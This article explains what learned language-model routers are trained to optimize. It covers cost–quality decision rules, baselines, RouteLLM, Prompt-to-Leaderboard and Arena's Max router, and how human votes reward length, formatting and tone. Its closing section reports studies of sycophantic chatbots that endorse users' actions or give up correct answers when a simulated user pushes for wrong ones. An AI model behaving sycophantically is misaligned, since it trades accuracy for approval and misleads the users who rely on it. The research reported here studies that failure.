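# What learned language model routers are trained to optimize

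## What a model router is and where its target comes from

A language model router is a program that reads a request and decides which of several language models, called its pool, will answer it. Routers exist mainly because models differ so much in price. When *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) described a router trained on human votes, the largest Claude model cost $75 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) and the smallest cost $1.25.

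Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and a router can send the question to one of three models. Model A is small, gives terse answers, and costs 1 cent per answer. Model B costs 5 cents and writes long, warm, neatly arranged answers. Model C costs 10 cents and works through a problem before answering. The router receives only the question. It predicts how well each model would do, weighs the predictions against the prices, and forwards the question to one model.

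A cascade runs the cheap model first, inspects its answer, and tries a more expensive model only if that answer looks inadequate. A router has no answer to inspect, so its choice depends entirely on its prediction, and therefore on what its builders trained it to predict. The routing target is the quantity that training and tuning push a router to increase. Builders choose it as a measurable proxy for what they or their users want, and the two can differ.

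### The decision rule

Many routers pick the model i for which this difference is largest:

q̂ᵢ(x) − λ · ĉᵢ(x)

Here x is the request, q̂ᵢ(x) is the predicted quality of model i's answer, and ĉᵢ(x) is the predicted cost of producing it. The cost weight λ, which is zero or larger, is how much predicted quality the router will give up to save one unit of money. Cost is fairly easy to estimate from the length of the request, the model's average answer length and the price per token, but estimating quality requires a trained predictor.

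Suppose the router predicts qualities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 for models A, B and C on the ibuprofen question, and the models cost 1, 5 and 10 cents. If λ is 0.02 for each cent spent, predicted quality minus λ times cost is 0.48, 0.45 and 0.70, so the router picks C. If λ rises to 0.05, the scores become 0.45, 0.30 and 0.40, so it picks A.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that a rule of this form yields the highest expected quality attainable within a fixed average budget. The budget determines the cost weight λ, which is larger when the budget is smaller. When models tie, the optimal router chooses randomly between the cheapest and the most expensive of them, with probabilities that make average spending equal the budget. The proof takes the estimates as given, so a router with poor estimates will still choose badly. Quality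 can be accuracy, user preference or any other measure of performance, and the theorem does not establish whether the measure that q̂ estimates is worth maximizing.

With only two models, a strong one (more capable and more expensive) and a weak one, the rule becomes a threshold. The router escalates a request (sends it to the strong model) when the predicted gain in quality is at least λ times the extra cost. If the extra cost hardly varies between requests, this threshold is a single number that an operator can set directly.

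### The oracle, the best fixed model and the random router

Two reference points help interpret a router's score. The oracle is a hypothetical router that always picks the model that does best on each request, so its score is the upper limit. The best fixed model is the one that does best on average when it handles every request. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores on one benchmark of 68.01 for the best fixed model, 71.94 for the best trained router and 91.64 for the oracle. Another trained router scored 61.33, which is worse than sending every request to the best fixed model.

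Part of the measured gap between a router and the oracle is due to chance. If three models each have an even chance of answering a question correctly and each is run once, at least one will succeed seven times in eight, so an oracle built from the recorded results scores 87.5 percent. A router that has to choose a model beforehand can't score above 50 percent on average. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) therefore define the oracle by each model's true chance of success instead of its result on a single run. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and found that the usual method inflated the oracle's accuracy by up to 8.7 percent. After correction, the oracle still averaged 88.8 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the top model on each benchmark.

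The random router tests whether a router's choices justify their cost. It picks randomly between two chosen models, in proportions that give it the same average cost as the router under test. If a weak model gets 60 percent right at $1 per thousand requests and a strong one gets 80 percent right at $9, tossing a fair coin between them gets 70 percent right at $5. A router that spends $5 has to beat 70 percent to show that it has learned something useful. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a router that picks randomly from the whole pool of models, which is much easier to beat.

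How well learned routers appear to perform depends on the baseline. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned routers beat the best fixed model by a relative 14.6 percent. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings and found none that beat a router picking at random between two well-chosen models. The two studies also used different model pools and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the random router is the harder baseline to beat.

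### Four places where a target enters

Builders set a router's target through the labels it learns from, the loss that training reduces, the threshold or cost weight that turns its predictions into choices, and the metric they use to judge the finished router.

A label is the recorded outcome that a router learns from. It can be a human vote between two answers, a score from a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers), the result of checking an answer against a known solution, or something users did, such as switching to another model, which is a kind of signal used to train the router in ChatGPT. In practice, these sources are often combined. *LLM Router* (2026), a study that predicts success from models' internal activations, labels every answer right or wrong, but the grading method depends on the task: matching the chosen option in multiple-choice questions, running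 the code in programming tasks, and asking GPT-4o to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Labels help a router choose between models only where the models' results differ. In that study's pool of frontier models, all of them were right on 24 percent of questions and all were wrong on 14 percent, so the choice of model affected correctness on the remaining 62 percent.

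Votes need a further step, because each one compares two answers and grades neither. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a score s and predicts who wins from the difference:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If B has a score of 1.2 and A has a score of 0.4, B should win 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69 percent, of its comparisons with A. Equal scores give 50 percent. A router needs scores that vary with the request, because a single score per model would send every request to the same model. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions, so they don't show whether the two answers being compared are both excellent or both bad.

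Training minimizes a loss, which measures how far the router's predictions are from the labels. The same labels can produce different targets under different losses. Suppose a judge scores the answers of models A, B and C at 9, 8 and 2. Training the router to predict all three scores preserves the fact that B is nearly as good as A, while training it to predict only the winner treats B and C as equally wrong. *SWRouter* (2026), which deals with multi-turn conversations, trains its router to distinguish the top-scoring models from the bottom-scoring ones. The paper notes that such a ranking can be easy to learn even when every answer in it is poor, for instance because the prompt left out an earlier part of the conversation.

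An operator sets the threshold or cost weight after training and can change it without retraining the predictor. This setting determines how much predicted quality the router gives up to save money, with quality measured in the units of the training label. A loss of 0.1 in the probability of a correct answer is not equivalent to a loss of 0.1 in the share of votes won, so a cost weight that suits one kind of label may not suit another.

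The evaluation metric acts as a target even if training never used it, because builders keep the versions that score well. *SWRouter* takes its training labels and test scores from the same judge model, so a quirk of the judge can shape the router and go unnoticed in testing. *RouteJudge* (2026) instead asks users to vote between two anonymous answers from models that competing routers recommended, and credits the vote to those routers. The method of counting cost also affects the results. Wang and colleagues examined a policy that sends every question from a given benchmark to the same model. It beat random routing at the two lowest budgets when they charged each answer's actual cost, but not when they charged each model's average cost.

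### One rule, three sets of labels

Feng and colleagues treat all these learning signals as substitutes for a single objective, performance minus λ times cost, which builders observe in different forms. On that view, the choice of label depends only on what data is available. This would be right if votes, judges and answer keys ranked models the same way, apart from noise. Where their rankings differ, each label defines "performance" differently, and routers trained on them learn to choose different models.

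The table applies the decision rule to models A, B and C, which cost 1, 5 and 10 cents, with λ set to 0.02 for each cent of cost. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell lists the predicted quality of A, B and C in that order, then the model the rule picks. For votes, quality is the share of comparisons won against a fixed reference model. For judge scores, it is a grade between 0 and 1, and for correctness, it is the probability of a right answer.

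| Request (invented example) | Votes | Judge scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ibuprofen safe with my blood pressure tablets? | 0.40, 0.75, 0.60 → B | 0.45, 0.70, 0.85 → C | 0.50, 0.55, 0.90 → C |
| What is 17 percent of 2,340? | 0.50, 0.65, 0.55 → B | 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 → C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 → A |
| Fix this function, which fails on an empty list. | 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 → C | 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 → B | 0.60, 0.65, 0.95 → C |

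On the sum, each kind of label favours a different model. All three models can do the arithmetic, so correctness labels favour the cheapest. The invented voters prefer B's friendly explanation, and the invented judge prefers C because it shows its working. On the medical question, the voters again favour B, which is right little more than half the time. The judge makes a mistake on the code because it reads B's plausible repair without running it.

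For the three requests, the router trained on votes costs 20 cents and gives an expected 2.48 correct answers, while the one trained on correctness costs 21 cents and gives an expected 2.83. Yet a builder who tested both by votes would keep the router trained on votes, because its average vote share is 0.70 and the other's is 0.60.

Measured disagreements can be just as large. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on about 52,000 requests and graded the answers with a judge model. For two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also checked the chosen option against the answer key. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the largest model led the smallest by 15.9 percentage points under the judge's grading and 28.9 under the key. On MedQA, a medical test, the judge overstated the lead, putting it at 50.7 points instead of 40.4.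 The judge often withheld full marks from answers with the right option, and it gave full marks to confident medical answers that ended on a wrong option. A router trained on the judge's scores would send too few general questions to the large model and would overrate that model on medical ones.

Part of that gap has causes other than the judge's taste. A length limit cut off 65 percent of the MMLU answers, and the judge tended to score unfinished answers lower. The judge was also one of the four models being tested. A different judge and a looser limit might well shrink the disagreement, but a builder who had only the judge's scores could not have seen that there was one.

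### Routers in use in late 2026

Routing is now an ordinary part of commercial AI services. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (November 18, 2026) describes a router that estimates how well each of more than 40 models would answer a prompt, then chooses one according to a setting for quality, cost or a balance of the two. It runs in 32 regions and works inside coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, where a single task can involve dozens of routing decisions. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) introduced a competing router on September 30, which uses a classifier to assess the stakes of a request, among other things. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the product is in public beta, and Cloudflare's own benchmark puts its success rate ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost.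 In August, *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May, but users can also choose a model by hand, so the user count does not show how many people have their requests directed by a learned router.

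## Routers trained on human votes

Three generations of routers have learned from votes cast on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. The site shows a visitor answers to the same prompt from two unnamed models, and the visitor votes for the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison, which the site calls a battle, leaves a record of the prompt, the two answers and the vote.

### How RouteLLM turned votes into a router

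Ong and colleagues built RouteLLM in 2024 to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that cost about a hundredth as much. Both models are now obsolete, but the procedure still shows what a router can learn from votes.

RouteLLM started with 80,000 human votes, each comparing answers from two models. It set 5,000 aside for validation and dropped very short prompts, which left 65,000 votes across 64 models. Those models form 2,016 possible pairs, so the average pair had only about 32 votes, far too few to learn which requests GPT-4 answers better than Mixtral.

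To get more votes for each comparison, RouteLLM pooled the models. It sorted the 64 into ten tiers by leaderboard score, setting the boundaries to keep scores within each tier as close as possible. The top two tiers, with seven models, became the strong class, and the third tier, with 17, became the weak class. A vote for GPT-4 over Mixtral now counted the same as a vote for Claude 1 over Vicuna-33B. As a result, the router learned when a highly rated model tends to beat a somewhat lower-rated one, rather than when one specific model beats another. The ratings also come from votes, so votes determined both which models counted as strong and which answers won.

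The training data leaves out the answers, because a router has to choose a model before any answer is written. Each example contains only the request and whether the stronger model won, the weaker model won, or they tied. The data therefore doesn't show whether a voter preferred an answer because it was correct or because it was friendlier.

The router's predictor has adjustable parameters θ and gives a probability for each outcome l of a request q. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most likely:

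maximize over θ: Σ log P_θ(l | q)

Suppose the strong model won 70 of 100 battles on nearly identical requests. A prediction of 0.7 gives the highest total score, because a higher prediction loses more on the other 30 battles than it gains on the 70. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the share of voters who prefer the strong model's answer.

The router sends a request to GPT-4 if P(strong wins | q) is at least a threshold α, and to Mixtral otherwise. A request with a predicted probability of 0.7 goes to GPT-4 if α is 0.6 and to Mixtral if α is 0.8. Raising α saves money because fewer requests go to GPT-4.

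This is the two-model threshold rule with the strong model's chance of winning a vote in place of the expected gain in quality. The two can differ widely, because a vote records which answer was better but not by how much. For example, the strong model might write a slightly nicer birthday poem nine times in ten. On a question about a drug dose, the models might tie 60 percent of the time, with the weak one making a dangerous mistake the other 40 percent. With α at 0.6, the router sends the poem request to the strong model and the drug question to the weak one.

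Ong and colleagues tried four kinds of predictor. Similarity-weighted ranking fits new Bradley–Terry scores for the strong and weak classes on every request, giving more weight to past votes on similar prompts. Matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems, learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with a numerical summary of the request to produce a Bradley–Terry score. The other two predictors, BERT (a small model from 2018) and the much larger Llama 3 8B, are language models retrained to output the probability directly.

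### How much of the gap the routers recovered

To score a router, Ong and colleagues asked how much of the distance between the weak and the strong model it makes up. If r is the average quality of the answers, then:

performance gap recovered = (r_router − r_weak) / (r_strong − r_weak)

On MMLU, a general knowledge test, GPT-4 scored 81 and the halfway point between Mixtral and GPT-4 was 75, so Mixtral scored about 69. A router that scored 78 would recover three quarters of the gap. Sending every request to GPT-4 would recover the whole gap but save no money, so the metric is the average recovery across ten different shares of requests sent to GPT-4. A random router recovers about the same share of the gap as the share of requests it sends to GPT-4, such as 30 percent for 30 percent, so its average is 0.5. A router does better only if it picks out the requests on which GPT-4 helps most.

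RouteLLM tests its routers on three benchmarks. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions, and a judge model grades the answers. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and GSM8K has over 1,000 school mathematics problems, both with known answers.

They also trained versions of each router on extra labels. One set came from about 1,500 MMLU questions held back from the test, where they picked the winning model by checking both models' answers against the answer key. The other set contained about 120,000 comparisons between GPT-4 and Mixtral, judged by GPT-4. They took the requests and GPT-4's answers from an existing dataset, Nectar, which kept the total cost to around $700. GPT-4 was therefore grading its own answers, and judge models have biases. These comparisons also outnumbered the human votes by nearly two to one, so a router trained on both learned mostly from GPT-4's judgments.

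The table gives the average share of the gap that each router recovered. The random router's figure is 0.50 throughout.

| Router | MT Bench, votes only | MT Bench, votes and judge | MMLU, votes only | MMLU, votes and answer key | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
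| BERT | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

When trained on votes alone, every router except BERT beat chance on MT Bench. On MMLU, the best router barely beat chance, and on GSM8K all four did worse than chance, which means they tended to send GPT-4 the wrong problems. Adding the extra labels raised every router above chance on every benchmark. On MMLU, 1,500 questions with checked answers were enough to do this, although they made up only about 2 percent of the training data.

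The savings differ just as much between benchmarks. On MT Bench, a random router needed 3.66 times as many GPT-4 calls as the best trained router to recover half the gap. The ratio was 1.41 on MMLU and 1.49 on GSM8K. The paper's headline claim that routing more than halves costs therefore depends on MT Bench, the open-ended benchmark.

The routers trained on votes and judge labels also worked on two pairs of models that they had not been trained to route between, again on MT Bench. The best router recovered an average of 0.77 of the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the same average for two sizes of Llama 3.1. The routers had evidently learned something about requests in general, not only about GPT-4 and Mixtral.

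### Unfamiliar questions or the wrong measure?

Ong and colleagues think the routers trained on votes failed on MMLU and GSM8K because the questions were unlike the training prompts. They measured the similarity between each benchmark question and its closest training prompt, then averaged these similarities across each benchmark. The average was 0.61 for MT Bench, 0.48 for MMLU and 0.49 for GSM8K. Adding the extra labels raised these figures to 0.65, 0.57 and 0.53, and the routers also improved. If this is the whole explanation, there is nothing wrong with votes as labels, and enough votes on exam-style questions would have fixed the problem.

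A rival explanation is that votes measure something other than correctness. Voters may favour a longer or better formatted answer, and they often ask questions they don't know the answer to. A router trained on their votes learns to predict when voters prefer GPT-4, which may not be when GPT-4 is right and Mixtral is wrong. This explanation predicts the same results, because grading an open-ended MT Bench answer for overall quality is close to what a voter does, while MMLU and GSM8K are scored only on correctness.

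The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the questions and the type of label changed together. The answer-key labels came with MMLU questions, and the judge's labels came with Nectar's requests. The benchmark that most resembled the training prompts also had the grading that most resembled voting. A cleaner test would collect human votes on the same 1,500 MMLU questions. The problem was unfamiliarity if those votes helped the router as much as the answer key did, and the votes themselves if they helped much less.

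BERT's result fits neither explanation well, since BERT did badly on the most familiar benchmark, where the grading was also closest to voting. The paper attributes this to having too little data for a model of BERT's size, but Llama 3 8B, which is far larger, did almost as well as matrix factorization on the same votes. The paper acknowledges that routers trained on the same data differed widely for reasons it could not identify.

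Later evidence from the same website makes the rival explanation more plausible. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims, taken from about 170,000 battles and checked by AI search agents. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate, and Arena called the two signals "largely orthogonal". But the audit compares whole models, while a router needs to know which model is better on a given request. The audit also measures whether claims are true rather than whether the model solved the problem, and a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer. The audit gives good reason to doubt votes as a measure of accuracy, but it doesn't establish why RouteLLM failed on school mathematics.

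### A separate leaderboard for every request

RouteLLM's tiers separated strong models from weak ones but did not distinguish between strong models. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tiers with a predicted score for every model on every request.

An ordinary leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score, averaged over all visitors' prompts. Only 0.6 percent of Arena's prompts concern SQL, the database language, so they hardly affect the ranking. A stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, which would require collecting around a million votes in total. Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids the need for so many votes by using a language model to generalize from votes on related prompts.

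The router is a small language model with one output for each model in the pool, in place of the layer that predicts the next word. For a request z, these outputs are the scores θ(z), which replace the fixed scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded votes, as in RouteLLM, but with up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. Versions range from 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

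The predictions were tested on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin toss, and the best request-specific scores improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. The wording of a request evidently contains a lot of information about which answer people will prefer.

Visitors can also vote that both answers are bad. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no use for such a vote, since it deals only in differences between scores. For the routers that they put on the live site, Frick and colleagues added an imaginary "bad" model with a score fixed at zero:

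P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The predicted chance of a "both bad" vote is about 6 percent if both models have a score of 2, and about 79 percent if both have a score of −2. The scores now indicate whether an answer is likely to be good enough by voters' standards, as well as which answer is better.

### Choosing a model within a budget

With no spending limit, the router sends each request to the model with the highest predicted score. With a limit, it solves a linear programme, a problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. Frick and colleagues let the router choose at random, with probability π_b for each model b:

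maximize Σ π_b · w_b

subject to Σ π_b · c_b ≤ C, with every π_b at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Here c_b is the cost of model b, C is the budget, and w_b is model b's predicted win rate against a chosen mix of opponents.

In the ibuprofen example, models A, B and C have invented vote shares of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.60 and cost 1, 5 and 10 cents. With a budget of 3 cents, the best policy is to choose between A and B with a fair coin toss, which costs 3 cents on average and wins 57.5 percent of votes. With 5 cents, the router always picks B. It still does so with 10 cents, even though the budget now covers C, the model most likely to be right.

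The programme applies the budget to each request separately, so money left over from an easy request can't pay for a harder one. Suppose the next request is the invented percentage sum, with vote shares of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.55. Under a limit of 3 cents per request, the router tosses the coin again and averages 57.5 percent over the two requests. If the limit applied only to the average cost, the router could use B for the medical question and A for the sum, which would average 62.5 percent at the same average cost. A single cost weight λ for all requests allows this kind of transfer.

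The same paper also proves a theorem about two definitions of the best router. The first is the router that wins the most votes against the chosen opponents. The second is the router that would rank highest if it were placed on the leaderboard as a model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, both definitions lead to the same linear programme. They can lead to different routers if preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The theorem makes the routing target unusually explicit, since the optimal router is by definition the one that ranks highest on the vote leaderboard. The paper's procedure also estimates the router's leaderboard position before release.

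### Results on votes and on checked answers

In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four versions of the router on Chatbot Arena as if they were ordinary models. These routers chose among 34 models and took part in 8,616 comparisons. The best version scored 1389, and the best single model in the pool, an experimental Google Gemini model, scored 1364. On the usual Elo scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of head-to-head votes.

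The exact size of the lead is uncertain, because picking the best of four results tends to overstate the winner's advantage. The top version had 1.5 billion parameters and beat the larger ones, which the paper attributes to chance. But all four versions outscored Gemini. The lead was also wider when each contestant was judged on its worst category of prompt, with the best router 51 points ahead of the best single model. The 7-billion-parameter router sensibly sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

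The same paper has the best evidence that a router can also learn something about correctness from votes. On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively checkable answers, the 7-billion-parameter router scored 59.3 when choosing from a smaller pool of 14 models. The best single model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.2, and choosing from the pool at random would give about 46. ChatGPT-4o, which did well with voters, scored only 49.4. A router that had learned only which models were popular would probably have used it often and scored lower. This router chose models that answer correctly, although it was trained only on preferences.

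That counts against the view that votes contain no useful information about correctness. It also gives some support to Ong and colleagues' explanation, because Prompt-to-Leaderboard was trained on over 20 times as many votes, which were more likely to include similar questions. But the router only matched the best fixed model. Its lead of 0.1 points is about one question in a thousand, and a router could match Claude's score by sending it nearly every question. The five smaller versions of the router scored between 54.9 and 58.4, below both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the pool. "Prompt-to-Leaderboard" reports that even the 1.5-billion-parameter version matched or beat the top single models, but that version scored 58.4, slightly below them.

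### Max, Arena's own router

On February 4, 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, trained on more than 5 million votes. Arena tested one version anonymously in battles under the codename theta-hat, and that version ranked first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* uses the symbol θ̂, read "theta-hat", for its fitted scores, so the codename suggests a similar method.

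The version that Arena made the default for ordinary chats is also designed to answer quickly. It scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Waiting time takes the place of the monetary cost that other routers try to reduce. A score five points lower means losing less than one vote in a hundred against the same opponent. The loss in correct answers may be larger, since slower models often spend the extra time reasoning.

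In May 2026 Arena extended Max to web search, images and front-end coding. Arena reports that the new version outranked every model in its pool in all the categories it covers except two kinds of image editing, where it came second. For prompts that include an image, it sent 62 percent to a version of GPT-5.2. It finished 3 points ahead of the best single model, nearly a tie, and responded over 20 seconds faster. Arena set the balance between strength and speed separately for each category, favouring strength for edits to a single image and speed for edits involving several images.

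These comparisons cover only the models that Max could choose from when Arena last trained it, and rankings change quickly. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Arena's text scores for the week of November 16 to 22, when a version of Gemini 4 was first at 1527 and the tenth-place model scored 1501. Max's February score of 1500 would now fall just outside the top ten, although Arena has updated the router since then. A router with a score for every model needs votes on a new model before it can use that model well. RouteLLM avoided that problem by learning only about strong and weak classes of models, but this made its choices much coarser.

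### Training and testing on the same kind of vote

Prompt-to-Leaderboard and Max both learned from Arena's votes and reached first place in rankings based on votes from the same site. The tests were fair to the extent that the routers could not have succeeded by memorizing, because visitors submitted new prompts and cast new votes. The routers' scores are good evidence that they predict what Arena's visitors will prefer.

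The same scores can't be used to detect a flaw in the votes. If visitors overrate confident answers, the router learns to choose models that sound confident, other visitors vote for those answers, and its score goes up. Such a flaw would also affect people who never vote, because Max is the default in Arena's one-to-one chats, where users see a single answer from a model that earlier voters are predicted to like.

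Results outside the voting system are more modest. Prompt-to-Leaderboard beat every individual model on votes but only matched the best of them on LiveBench. Arena also tested Max on standard benchmarks, for which it had not specifically optimized the router, and describes the results as on par with the top models. The routers may have gained more in appeal than in accuracy. Alternatively, a single model may have been best at most of the benchmark questions, which would leave any router little to add. Comparing each router with the oracle on those benchmarks would help decide between these explanations, because it would show how much improvement was possible.

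According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site began ranking models in July 2026 with reward models, which are trained on preferences to give answers numerical scores. These reward models learned from Arena's votes, so a vote-trained router ranked this way would be scored by a prediction of the same votes it was trained to predict. By contrast, an optional ranking that Arena introduced the same month gives factual accuracy a weight of 25 percent. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as that weight rises, and ranking Max this way would show whether it also loses points.

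The newest version of Max moves partly away from votes. On October 12, 2026, Arena released a router for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and reported top-level performance at 37 percent lower cost than the leading models. The router competes on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that measures how much better or worse a model does than the average one, without depending on votes between two answers. Arena lists task success and steerability among the signals the leaderboard combines. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* describes these signals as behavioural and includes users' comments after each turn among them. A failed task is often easier to notice than a wrong fact, so these signals may follow correctness more closely than votes do. But they still come from users, who can be satisfied with work containing undetected errors.

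## What votes reward besides correct answers

Arena's staff and several research groups have found that length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user affect votes, as well as accuracy.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on the site and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

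P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · z)

As before, s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The difference in style between the two answers is z, and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS also normalized the features to make their weights comparable. It fits the scores and weights together, a method it calls style control, to estimate how each model would do against opponents that write in the same style.

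Length had the largest weight, at 0.249. If two models have equal scores, an answer that is one unit longer on the normalized scale wins about 56 percent of votes. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so voters' apparent preference for lists mostly overlapped with their preference for long answers.

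With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so its lead did not depend on the style features LMSYS measured.

These figures come from votes already cast, and length can be a sign of quality. A step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is longer and also more likely to be right. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed arena, points out that the LMSYS analysis could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of a better answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this more directly by generating answers with deliberate flaws and asking crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical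 mistakes.

Voters still tend to favor longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected human votes on ten models, the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes.

### Tone

In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, extended the analysis to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. A language model labelled each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64 percent of their battles against neutral ones and 78 percent against negative ones.

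Better models may also write more cheerfully, and those win rates aren't adjusted for this. When the calculation included the model, length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral tone had a weight of −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no separate effect. Even so, the adjustment moved Grok-3 down the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 up.

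Voters don't always prefer the more cheerful answer. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Voters also don't seem to want politeness for its own sake. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human preferences and found a preference for polite answers in all of them except Arena's.

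### Models tuned and selected to win votes

Developers can train for these tastes. On April 8, 2025, LMArena stated that a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had advertised a score of 1417 for this "experimental chat version", but Meta released a different model to the public.

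LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had optimized this version for "conversationality". LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AI News reported. The drop shows that tuning for voters can change a model's rank considerably, but not how much of the original score came from style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

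A developer can also get a similar result without training for votes, by testing many versions and publishing the one that scores best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million battles and found that a few companies could test models privately and withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

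To see how much selection could add, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points or more, so chance could explain the first gap and much of the second.

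If a version wins because voters like its style, later voters will like it too, and a router trained on their votes will learn to choose that version. An advantage due to luck instead fades as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also trained one base model on three mixtures of data, with 0, 30 or 70 percent taken from Arena battles. They compared each trained model with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent). Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena, but the models may also have become better at answering open-ended requests, which MMLU doesn't measure.

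### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It is harder to count than headings or emoji, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control what people read.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticize their actions.

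Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13 percent more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot. After those chats, they were also 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Warmth had no significant effect on quality ratings, so a friendly tone alone does not explain why people preferred replies that endorsed them.

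*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on neutral knowledge questions, so a benchmark of such questions would not have distinguished them. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9 percent of the time, the default version 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

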